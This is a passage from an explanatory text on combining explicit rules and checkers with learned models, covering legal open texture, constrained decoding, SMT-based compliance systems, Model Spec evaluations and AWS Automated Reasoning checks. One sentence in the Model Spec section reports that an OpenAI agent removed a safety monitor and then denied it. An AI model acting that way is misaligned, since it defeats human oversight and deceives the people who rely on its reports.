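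A programmer can remove the penumbra by defining the term precisely. For instance, the park's gate could refuse anything that has a motor and weighs more than 50 kilograms. The program then gives a definite answer for every object, but somebody has had to decide whether to admit electric wheelchairs, and the program will apply that decision whether or not it was sensible.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller challenged the idea that language could fix a core at all. Fuller imagined that some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, so it falls in Hart's core, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. On Fuller's view, nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose.

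If Fuller is right, an explicit check can guarantee that the system follows the text of a rule, but not that it serves the rule's purpose. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline and children had this weakness. But this doesn't mean that somebody must always be free to make exceptions. Schauer thinks the debate reflects a deeper disagreement about how formal a legal system should be, and different systems can choose differently. In *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011), Schauer also rejects Hart's view that legal rules must be open to unforeseen exceptions. A park could refuse the memorial because it doesn't trust its gatekeepers to judge purposes. A shop could hold to $200 for the same reason and send the hard cases to a manager.

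People also differ in how they read a rule. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, found that a rule's moral purpose influenced people who judged spontaneously, while those in conditions that encouraged analysis kept closer to the rule's text. A company that wants to know whether its wording is exact should therefore test it on several people, preferably not only the lawyers who drafted it.

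### Whether better models make the check unnecessary

Kong and colleagues argue from evidence, theory and cost that AI systems will still need a separate check as models improve, though only the argument from cost is really convincing. Many researchers expect the need to fade, because deep learning has repeatedly overtaken systems with hand-written knowledge, and a strong enough model might make so few mistakes that checking it separately would be a waste of effort.

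Their evidence includes GPT-5's 33% score on a set of difficult Sudoku variants. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the score is a poor guide to what models can do now, let alone later. Their theoretical argument relies on a result that any such model must get some inputs wrong. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish how often those inputs occur. If they are rare enough, the model could still be more reliable than the computer it runs on.

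A better argument for an explicit rule is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A program can check a completed Sudoku in under a microsecond. AKOrN, a neural solver, gets 89.5% of unfamiliar puzzles right. If a checker accepts those solutions and sends the other 10.5% of puzzles to a conventional solver, every solution the system returns satisfies the rules. A better neural solver would leave less work for the conventional one, but the check takes so little computation that there would still be no good reason to remove it.

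This applies only under Kong and colleagues' conditions: people can specify the constraint, checking a solution is easier than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Their examples other than Sudoku are less clear-cut. In code generation, GPT-4's success rate rose from 80% to 91% when the system tested its code and tried again, but the model wrote the tests itself, and passing tests doesn't prove that code is correct. In a delivery-routing task, repeated refinement reduced the share of routes that broke a constraint from 38.22% to 0.03%, but some violations will still get through unless something blocks them.

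The paper also states that a purely neural system would refute its argument by violating constraints in under 1% of cases on a benchmark, fixed in advance, of unfamiliar problems. This is an odd threshold for a paper about certainty, because a system that barely met it would complete 1,000 independent steps without a violation only about once in 23,000 attempts. Current or future models may well pass the threshold, but a tax office would still have the same reasons to want a check.

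Another suggestion is to have a second model judge the first. This can help a lot, as the arithmetic of review shows, and it is often the only option for standards, since no SMT solver can decide whether a reply was considerate. But a learned judge sometimes accepts what it should reject. A company that uses one to enforce the $200 limit pays more for a less reliable check than a single comparison.

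A capable model could also call an exact tool, such as a calculator or a solver, on its own. Kong and colleagues report that the model may answer without calling the tool, describe the problem to it incorrectly, or ignore the result. Developers can stop the model from skipping the tool or ignoring its result by putting the check where the model can't bypass it. This doesn't prevent errors in describing the problem, because a sound checker will approve a correct answer to the wrong problem.

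### Prose rules and the Model Spec

AI companies publish long documents of rules for their models, which are easy to confuse with the rules discussed so far. One of the best known, OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes "hard rules", which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. Most hard rules forbid something, such as helping someone build a bomb.

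"Hard" here describes who has the authority to change a rule, not whether a program enforces it. The company uses the text to guide training and evaluation, and the resulting learned model tends to follow it. In the same post, OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and gives reasons why its models' behaviour can depart from the text, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI's products also include monitoring and other enforcement outside the model.

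Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They wrote 596 test conversations covering 225 of its provisions. In one, a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The compliant reply is one haiku. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

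Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, since they don't weight the provisions by importance or by how often they matter in practice. The tests also use everyday conversations, with no attempt to trick the model. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, was also the highest-scoring model, which is another reason for caution. Still, compliance improved over the generations but never reached 100%, as one would expect from prose rules. A few lines of code could block any reply longer than a haiku, but they couldn't ensure that the haiku was romantic.

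In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, which is the foundation, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people choose for themselves, and taking care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most rules remain defaults and that firm limits apply only where people need protection.

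The revised text warns models against following instructions only literally, which fails in cases nobody anticipated, and against privately deciding what people "really" want, which substitutes the model's judgment for theirs. So if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes the discussion of letter and spirit but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

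This is Fuller's side of the argument applied to machines, and it seems right for most of what a general assistant does. Nobody could write the if-then rules for advising someone about an email. But relying on the model's judgment is a much worse way to enforce a spending limit, because a customer's moving explanation of why the shop would want to make an exception is exactly the sort of context that a model with good judgment ought to consider.

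Prose rules also let outsiders see what a company intends. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's rules and found that the company had moved its principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Critics can object to such a change because the company wrote it down, but they would need other evidence to find out how the model behaves. A week before the revision, Constantin reports, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

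### A test for particular requirements

An organization deciding whether a requirement needs an explicit part can ask four things about it:

- **Would the expected violations be unacceptable?** Multiply the number of actions by a realistic error rate and by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of writing and maintaining a rule. If one violation would be intolerable, the average doesn't matter.
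- **Do people agree on what the wording requires?** Give several people the same 20 borderline cases and have them decide separately. If they disagree, either the wording needs work or the requirement is a standard.
- **Can the program get the facts from somewhere other than the model it is checking?** A price from the till will do. A price that the model reports from the conversation won't.
- **Will the organization accept the rule's answer when it seems silly?** If not, the rule should send such cases to a person.

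For the refund shop, this gives:

| Requirement | Difficulty | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic refund above $200 | None, if the amount comes from the payment system | An explicit check on every refund |
| Refund goods older than 30 days only if damaged | The program depends on a classifier's view of a photograph | An explicit rule, with a person looking at expensive items |
| Treat upset customers sensibly | People disagree about what it requires | Written guidance for the model, and regular review of a sample |
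| Never threaten a customer | One violation is too many, but nobody can define every threat | A learned judge, and a person to approve risky messages |

The argument for explicit rules doesn't help with the last row, where a requirement must always hold but nobody can state it exactly. The shop can forbid some specific things, such as any mention of the customer's home address, and check for those exactly. For the rest of the requirement, it has only a probability that a message complies. If that isn't good enough, the shop shouldn't let the model send messages to angry customers on its own.

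## Ways to combine rules with a learned model

Once an organization decides that a requirement needs an explicit rule, it has to choose where to apply it. Developers can apply the rule during training, while the model generates its output, in place of the model's own reasoning, or as a check on a finished proposal. Of the 273 studies reviewed by Stan and colleagues, 71 put symbolic knowledge into training and 123 used hybrid designs that combine symbols and networks. The other 79 extracted rules from trained networks, which may help explain a model but doesn't constrain it.

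### Rules in training

Training reduces a "loss", a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Developers can include a rule in training by adding a second number, which measures how far the outputs are from obeying the rule. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed one such number, called semantic loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule, assuming each output is independently true with the probability the network gives it.

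Suppose the refund shop's network has two separate outputs, "approve" and "refuse", and exactly one must be true. For one request the network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3:

| Approve | Refuse | Probability | Obeys the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | Yes |
| False | True | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | Yes |
| True | True | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | No |
| False | False | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | No |

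The probability of obeying the rule is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. If training moves the outputs to 0.9 and 0.1, the probability rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to about 0.20. The loss reaches zero when one output is 1 and the other is 0, even if the wrong output is 1, because the rule doesn't specify which is correct. Developers therefore train on the ordinary loss plus a weight times the semantic loss.

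Semantic loss doesn't need right answers, so a network can also learn from unlabelled examples. When a network had only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, adding semantic loss raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. However, a generic penalty for uncertain predictions raised it to 96.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on using semantic loss.

More complicated rules are a better test. Xu and colleagues trained one small network to find the shortest path across a grid with some edges missing, and another to predict people's ranking of four types of sushi from their ranking of six others. Each network produces many yes-or-no outputs, which must together form a path or a ranking.

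| Result on test cases | Ordinary training | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Output is a valid path | 7.0% | 69.9% |
| Output is the correct path | 5.6% | 28.5% |
| Output is a valid ranking | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Output is the correct ranking | 1.0% | 13.6% |

These are large improvements, but 30% of the predicted paths were still not valid paths. The networks were deliberately simple and are now old, so a modern one would probably break the rules less often. It still wouldn't be guaranteed to follow them, because the penalty applies only during training.

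The method can also take a lot of computation. Twenty yes-or-no outputs have over a million combinations, too many to add up at every training step. Xu and colleagues avoid this by first compiling the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that gives the same total, but for some rules the compilation is very hard.

### Rules that restrict the output

For a rule as simple as "exactly one", developers rarely need a penalty. The program can take the output with the highest score, so that exactly one is always true. Constrained decoding similarly enforces much more complicated rules on the output of language models.

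A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. A constrained decoder works out which tokens a rule permits at that point, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose the model is deciding on a refund for a $230 purchase, with "approve" at 0.5, "deny" at 0.3 and "refer" at 0.2. If the rule forbids "approve", the decoder removes it and divides the other probabilities by the remaining 0.5, so "deny" becomes 0.6 and "refer" becomes 0.4. The model can't approve the refund, but its choice between denying it and referring it to a clerk is no more reliable than before.

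The most common use is to make a model fill in a form that other software can read, usually in JSON, a standard text format for data. A schema lists the fields and what each may contain, such as an amount from 0 to 200. The decoder guarantees that a completed form fits the schema, but not that the entries are true. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes a small model that had to schedule a 30-minute meeting with Leo. It produced a valid calendar entry with the right date, time and topic, but set the length to 180 minutes.

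Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it can't lower the probability of the right answer if the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same, the rule permits the right answer, and at least one permitted token always has some probability. Masking divides the right answer's original probability by Z, which is never above 1. Z is the product of the shares of probability on permitted tokens at each step on the way to that answer.

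The proof is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because it counts an invalid answer as simply wrong. Suppose the model writes a decision and then a reason, and the shop's schema accepts only "deny, late" and "refer, price":

| Answer | Model's own probability | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| "Deny, rude" (forbidden) | 0.54 | 0 |
| "Deny, late" | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| "Refer, price" | 0.40 | 0.40 |

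The model starts with "deny" 60% of the time and usually follows it with a forbidden reason. The decoder removes "rude" only after the model has written "deny", so only "late" can follow. If "refer, price" is the right answer, the model is right 40% of the time in both columns. With the constraint, the other 60% of answers are wrong but look valid, whereas without it the shop's software would have rejected 54% of all answers and could have passed those requests to a clerk.

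Ray's main experiment, which tested three small models on simple puzzles, had a similar result. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of outputs that were valid but wrong also rose, from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share that was both correct and usable hardly changed, going from 12.0% to 11.0%.

Ray's calendar task is harder to reconcile with the proof. One of the models produced valid entries every time with or without enforcement, but with enforcement its accuracy over 200 requests fell from 91.5% to 48.0%, almost entirely because of wrong durations. The decoder may have forbidden the spacing or field order the model normally uses for correct entries. In that case the proof wouldn't apply, because the rule would have excluded the model's usual right answer.

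Larger models lose less accuracy, and most of the loss does not come from the decoder. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that merely asking open-weight models for a format such as JSON lowered their accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while the decoder accounted for 1.6. Three newer closed models lost almost nothing when asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, dropped 59 points in mathematics when the decoder enforced XML, another data format, so developers should test their own combination of model and format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format fixed across eleven open models and report gains of up to 17.4% from constraints that also ruled out impossible answers, such as a five-letter answer when the question needs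 four letters.

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely before filling in the form. Ray recommends this too, and it seems the sensible default.

The guarantee also depends on the software that does the masking. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six masking engines on about 10,000 schemas, most of them from real use, and found that the best supported twice as many as the worst. The commercial engines accepted fewer schemas but almost always enforced those they accepted. Speed also varied. On one set of schemas, a model took about 15 milliseconds per token without constraints and twice as long with two of the engines. A third engine, Guidance, cut the time to about 6 milliseconds because it fills in tokens without running the model when the schema allows only one option.

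### A model that reads and a solver that reasons

Constrained decoding leaves the decision to the model. Developers can instead use the model only to extract facts from text, and have a separate program apply the rule to those facts. In the refund shop, the model would extract "damaged: yes, days: 45" from a customer's email, and the program would apply the refund formula to those values.

In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested whether the separate program makes a difference. One task was to recognize hearsay, which in US evidence law is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. If a witness testifies that Susan said Tom was in town, Susan's statement is hearsay when it is offered to prove that Tom was there. The model had to find the statement and decide, for example, whether Susan made it outside court.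 Then either a logical reasoner or the model itself applied the definition. The scores below are average F1 scores over eleven models. F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Task | Reasoner applies the rule | Model applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is this evidence hearsay? | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Does this text apply the method to the task? | 88.9 | 80.4 |
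| Does this claim follow from a clinical trial's entry criteria? | 74.4 | 54.5 |
| Average | 79.8 | 70.1 |

Surprisingly, the models needed help with rules that had only three to five conditions joined by "and". In the clinical task, the main condition was nearly the same as the question, so the models must often have contradicted their own findings. The models scored 75.2 on average when they were simply shown a few examples and asked for the answer, so breaking the task into steps helped only when the reasoner did the last step. In the hearsay task, the reasoner made little difference, probably because the hard part was reading the evidence.

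The design fails where no rule determines the outcome. Sadowski and Chudziak also tested it on diagnosing respiratory infections, where the same symptoms can fit several illnesses. It scored 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.979 for showing the model examples.

#### An insurer with too little capital

Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, built a more ambitious system for financial law in Taiwan. The language model extracts the facts and also writes the legal rules as formulas, and an SMT solver works out what follows from them. One of their cases concerns a life insurer that the regulator had penalized.

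The system first collects the articles of law that the case cites and searches a database of 3,753 provisions for related ones. The model then turns them into formulas. The law sorts insurers into four levels by the ratio of their own capital to the capital their risks require, and a ratio from 50% up to 150% puts an insurer in level 3. In slightly simplified form, the rest is:

```
measures_done = plan_submitted and plan_executed
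                and person_removed and asset_approved
penalty       = (level = 3) and not measures_done
```

From the case, the model extracts a ratio of 111.09%, an improvement plan that the insurer submitted, and the fact that it didn't carry the plan out. The solver then does three things:

1. It checks that the legal formulas can all be true together. If they can't, the model has to rewrite them.
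2. It adds the facts and the assumption that there is no penalty. The answer is `unsat`, so on these formulas the insurer broke the law. The solver also names the formulas that conflict.
3. It keeps the law fixed and looks for the smallest number of facts to change so that no penalty applies. It proposes one change, `plan_executed` from false to true.

An insurer shouldn't rely on the third step as legal advice. The formulas also require `person_removed` and `asset_approved`, which the extracted facts don't mention. The system doesn't fix the values of such facts, so the solver can set them to true without counting this as a change. An insurer that carried out only the solver's plan might still face a penalty. The number of changes is also a poor measure of effort. Raising the insurer's capital by 80% would lift it to level 1, where no measures apply, but this also counts as a single change.

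Hsia and colleagues ran the system on 87 penalty cases. Human reviewers judged the model's first set of formulas correct in 86.2% of them. Typical errors were leaving out affected clients, failing to set a fine to zero where none was due, and writing formulas that contradicted each other. The section on translating written policies into logic covers such errors more generally.

The evaluation has a serious gap. All 87 cases had ended in a penalty, so it doesn't show how often the system would find a violation where there was none. The system's second step makes this worse, because if the solver finds no violation, the model rewrites the formulas until the solver finds one. Formulas that penalized every insurer in Taiwan would pass both automatic checks, and only the human reviewers could catch the error.

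The reported 100% accuracy at finding repairs is also less impressive than it looks, because Hsia and colleagues used the solver's own results as the correct answers. The solver took 0.004 seconds per repair, but this excludes the 37 seconds the model took on average to write the formulas.

Asking a model about each fact twice can limit the harm from its misreadings. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, ask a model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. If it can do both or neither, the system abstains. This raised their accuracy score by about 6 points on two sets of factual questions, but left some unanswered. The shop could ask whether a photograph shows damage and, separately, whether it shows undamaged goods. If the model says yes to both, the shop could send the request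 to a clerk, though this won't catch a model that is consistently wrong.

#### Formal rules that no solver applies

VERAFI, a system from Amazon Web Services that answers questions about company accounts, looks similar, but no solver applies its rules to an answer. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) had a language model translate accounting and regulatory requirements into more than 80 rules in a solver's language, each with an English version. One rule is that return on assets equals net income divided by average total assets. The system puts these rules in the model's prompt as guidance. Akinfaderin and Subramanian say they include both versions, but the prompt they publish contains only the English one.

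| System | Factually correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model with retrieved documents | 52.4% |
| The same, with a calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% |
| The same, with the rules in the prompt | 94.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the tools. The rules may well have helped, though a language model graded the answers and the questions covered only four companies. Although the "V" in VERAFI stands for "verified", nothing blocks an answer that breaks the rules, so the rules have the same standing as the prose rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. The prompt also tells the model not to mention the rules in its answer, so a reader can't see which ones it considered. A developer could fix the main problem by checking the figures in each answer against the formal versions of the rules before releasing it.

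### A model that proposes and a checker that decides

With such a check, VERAFI would become an example of the fourth design, in which the model proposes a complete answer or action and a separate program accepts or rejects it before it takes effect. AlphaProof works this way, with Lean as the checker, and so does the Sudoku setup in which a program tests every solution from a neural network.

If the checker is sound, the model can be very unreliable without causing violations, though its mistakes slow the system down. If each proposal is acceptable with probability q, and attempts are independent, the system needs 1/q attempts on average. For example, if one proposal in five is acceptable, it needs an average of five attempts.

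This depends heavily on soundness. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad proposals. If the model is right 20% of the time, about 4% of the accepted proposals are bad. If the model is right only 2% of the time, about 33% of them are bad, because the checker sees many more bad proposals for each good one. A weak model with many retries therefore needs a better checker than a strong model does.

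The experiment by Hsia and colleagues shows that a checker can catch invalid repairs but not a failure to find a valid one. They also asked a language model to find repairs without the solver, in 63 cases that had a repair and 24 that they had made impossible by adding contradictory requirements. The model claimed that 8 of the 24 impossible cases were fixable. A checker would have rejected any repair it proposed for those 8, since none could satisfy the requirements. Of the 63 fixable cases, the model repaired only 13. It wrongly reported that no repair existed for the other 50, so a checker would have had no proposal to check.

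Rejecting whole answers also avoids the distortion of constrained decoding. In the earlier example, the model gave "refer, price" a probability of 0.40 and "deny, late" 0.06. If the shop let the model finish each answer and discarded the forbidden ones, 87% of the accepted answers would be "refer, price", compared with 40% under constrained decoding. Each accepted answer would take 2.2 attempts on average. When acceptable answers are much rarer, as with a long form with many interacting fields, this can take too many attempts, and constrained decoding is the practical choice.

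The designer also has to decide what happens when no proposal passes the checker. The system can give the model the checker's reason for rejecting a proposal and let it try again, but the number of attempts needs a limit. After that, the system can hand the case to a person, use a default, or switch to a slower exact method, as the Sudoku arrangement does. The default has to meet the specification too. A default of "no refund" always respects the $200 limit, but it would break a rule that customers with damaged goods must get their money within 14 days. For a system that controls something moving, doing nothing may be the most dangerous option. The same problem arises with the shields and gateways that check an agent's actions.

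A solver can sometimes prove that no acceptable answer exists, whereas a model's failure to find one doesn't prove this. Hsia and colleagues' system returns "no feasible compliance" if no change to the facts would satisfy all the legal requirements. A firm that gets this result should look for a mistake in the formulas or a conflict in the law instead of continuing to search for a compliant answer.

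### Choosing among the four designs

The designs can work together. The shop could train its image classifier with a penalty for inconsistent outputs, have a language model turn the customer's email into a valid form, use the refund formula to decide the claim, and have the payment system reject any automatic refund above $200. The last check would enforce the limit even if everything before it failed. But it wouldn't help a customer who was refused a refund because the classifier mistook their broken $80 kettle for a working one.

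| Design | What it guarantees | What people must trust | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in training | Nothing about any single output, though violations usually become rarer | The model, and that real cases resemble the test cases | Extra computation in training, which is impractical for some rules |
| Constrained decoding | Every completed output has a permitted form | The schema and the decoding engine, and the model for the content | Some accuracy in certain models, and errors that are harder to notice |
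| Model reads, solver reasons | The conclusion follows from the formulas and facts the solver received | The formulas, the facts the model extracted, and the solver | Writing and reviewing the formulas; useless where no rule settles the outcome |
| Model proposes, checker decides | Every accepted proposal meets the specification | The specification, the checker and the facts it uses, but not the model | Rejected attempts, a fallback for when nothing passes, and any good proposals the checker wrongly rejects |

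## Translating written policies into logic

Before a solver could check the shop's refund policy, somebody had to turn an English sentence into a formula. A programmer can do this by hand for one sentence, and the Catala team did it for a whole benefits law. Companies with hundreds of pages of policy increasingly use language models instead. Researchers call this autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language that a machine can check.

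A solver's guarantees don't cover the translation of the policy into logic. If the policy allows 30 working days and the formula allows 30 calendar days, the solver will draw valid conclusions from the wrong rule, and nothing in its output will show the error.

### Where meaning gets lost

Sometimes the formulas have no variable for a relevant fact. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". Suppose the school's policy has been translated into a single rule that a student with a doctor's note may hand in homework late. The rule has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, so the translation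 of the student's sentence drops the word "fake". The solver then correctly proves from what remains that the student may hand in the homework late. AWS warns that its service might call the sentence valid for this reason.

Ambiguous words are harder to notice. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues report that the service's developers met several when they formalized Ryanair's refund policy. Passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but the policy doesn't make clear whether this includes people who took the delayed flight anyway. A formula must either include or exclude them, so a model that translates the sentence has to choose one reading, and it usually does so without flagging the choice.

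Exceptions cause trouble when they appear far from the rule they modify. Ryanair's policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later lists circumstances in which they qualify after all. The automatic translation produced, in slightly simplified form:

```
flight_operated and not travelled  =>  not refund
denied_boarding                    =>  refund
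```

If the airline denies a passenger boarding and the flight then leaves, the first formula forbids a refund and the second requires one. A person reading the policy would treat the second rule as an exception to the first. In ordinary logic, neither formula overrides the other, so together they imply that no such passenger can exist. Somebody has to add "unless the airline denied boarding" to the first rule.

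A solver can find a conflict like this, but it can't find an exception that nobody wrote down, and even a perfect translation of the policy would leave that exception out. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook of AWS says the scariest failures are silent ones, in which a gap in the policy authorizes an AI agent to do something its designers never intended.

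### How Amazon's checks work

The service translates the company's policy once, in advance, and then translates each of the chatbot's answers as it arrives. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first described the method, and An and colleagues' paper is a later version of that description.

The service splits the policy document into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables, each with an English description, and rules in a solver's language. If a rule is malformed, the model receives the error message and tries again. The service then joins the passages and merges variables whose descriptions are similar. Merging could introduce new mistakes, for example if "days since purchase" and "days since delivery" became one variable. The service produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document.

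People can then review the rules, although the service doesn't require it. An automatic check lists unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers who can't read formulas see them in stilted English generated from fixed templates rather than by a language model, which might embellish them. Reviewers can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect, or have a solver generate test cases from the rules.

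When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions. "You paid $80 for the kettle last week, so you'll get a refund" has the premises price = 80 and days = 7, and the conclusion that a refund is due. A solver compares the meanings of the three translations. By default, the service continues only if all three agree. The solver then compares the result with the policy and returns a verdict. With the shop's original policy, which allows refunds for recent purchases up to $200 and for damaged goods, the verdicts would look like this:

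| Verdict | What it means | An answer that would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the premises and the policy | "You paid $80 last week, so you'll get a refund" |
| Invalid | The policy rules the conclusion out | "It's undamaged and 45 days old, but you'll get a refund" |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | "It's 45 days old, so you won't get a refund" (it might be damaged) |
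| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy | An answer that puts the purchase date in the future |
| Translation ambiguous | The three translations differ | "You bought it about a month ago, so you'll get a refund" |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text | "Our staff love kettles" |

A seventh verdict, "too complex", covers text or formulas that exceed the system's limits.

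"Satisfiable" is often the most informative result, because the solver returns one situation in which the answer is right and another in which it is wrong. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits for $0.60 each, in packs of five, and use each one as a dollar toward up to half the admission. Seniors who use credits get only 25% off. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

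Without credits, the visitor pays $37.50 × 0.6 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is over budget. With credits, admission rises to $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. The visitor buys fifteen credits for $9, which cover $15 of this, and pays the other $23.125 in cash. The total is $32.125, or $35.34 with tax, six cents under budget. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

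The result in this example also depends on how the policy is translated. The formulas treat "the final expense" as the money the visitor actually spends. If the tax applied to the full $38.125 admission instead, the total with credits would be $35.94, and the chatbot would have been right. The solver can't determine which reading the park intended.

AWS's checks only report their findings. The company's own software has to decide whether to send the answer, have the model rewrite it, or ask the customer for more information. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026), Cook describes the checks as a way to filter out hallucinations after a model has answered, but they filter nothing unless the company builds that last step. (AWS Greenlight, a separate service, does block AI agents' actions that break company policy, as Pogorelec (2026), in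 *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports.)

### What the 99% figure measures

Amazon advertises "up to 99%" accuracy for these checks and also says they can steer a model toward answers that are provably consistent with a policy. These claims are compatible because "provable" applies to the solver's step from formulas to verdict, while the percentage comes from testing the whole process, including both translations. The word "policy" can also cause confusion, since AWS uses it for both the formulas and the document they came from.

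An and colleagues ran their test on a modified version of ConditionalQA, a set of questions about long documents, with answers that hold only under certain conditions. They started with 391 questions about 59 documents and made some correct answers wrong by removing a necessary condition, reversing the claim, or combining contradictory conditions. This gave them 377 valid answers and 186 that a checker shouldn't confirm. They tested each answer three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody reviewed or corrected the extracted policies before the test.

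They compared the service with language models that judged the answers directly, and with the prompts from FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether a document supports an answer. They also compared it with three tools for detecting unsupported claims (MiniCheck, RefChecker and SelfCheckGPT) and three research systems that translate text into logic (Logic-LM, Proof of Thought and LINC).

| Method | Wrongly approved (of 558) | Correctly approved (of 1,131) | "Soundness" | Share of approvals that were wrong |
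|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS checks, all three translations agree | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| AWS checks, two of three agree | 14 | 191 (16.9%) | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| AWS checks, one translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Model as judge, three votes, unanimous | 30 | 366 (32.4%) | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| Model as judge, three votes, majority | 35 | 410 (36.3%) | 97.9% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35 | 400 (35.4%) | 97.9% | 8.0% |
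| The same, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 (55.0%) | 97.1% | 7.3% |
| FACTS Grounding, sentence by sentence | 85 | 798 (70.6%) | 95.0% | 9.6% |
| FACTS Grounding, JSON version | 92 | 797 (70.5%) | 94.6% | 10.3% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole answer | 274 | 991 (87.6%) | 83.8% | 21.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 (86.3%) | 93.0% | 10.8% |
| RefChecker | 137 | 860 (76.0%) | 91.9% | 13.7% |
| MiniCheck | 195 | 954 (84.4%) | 88.5% | 17.0% |
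| Logic-LM | 33 | 210 (18.6%) | 98.0% | 13.6% |
| Proof of Thought | 189 | 817 (72.2%) | 88.8% | 18.8% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 (6.6%) | 99.9% | 1.3% |

"Soundness" here is a percentage, like the "nines" that Cook proposed at Dagstuhl, but An and colleagues specify how they calculate it. They divide the number of wrong approvals by the total number of decisions and subtract the result from one, so 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give 99.4%. By this measure, a checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would still score 67%, because two-thirds of the test answers were valid.

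The AWS service failed to confirm 85% of the valid answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. LINC, the only other method above 99%, failed to confirm even more and couldn't produce a verdict in 696 cases. An and colleagues prefer their measure because a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how often customers will receive a wrong approval. A customer looking at an answer marked "valid" would care more about the one-in-18 error rate among approvals.

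As with any imperfect checker, both figures depend on how often the chatbot is wrong. If half of its answers were wrong and the checker's error rates stayed the same, about 11% of the approvals would be wrong, although soundness would still be 99.1%.

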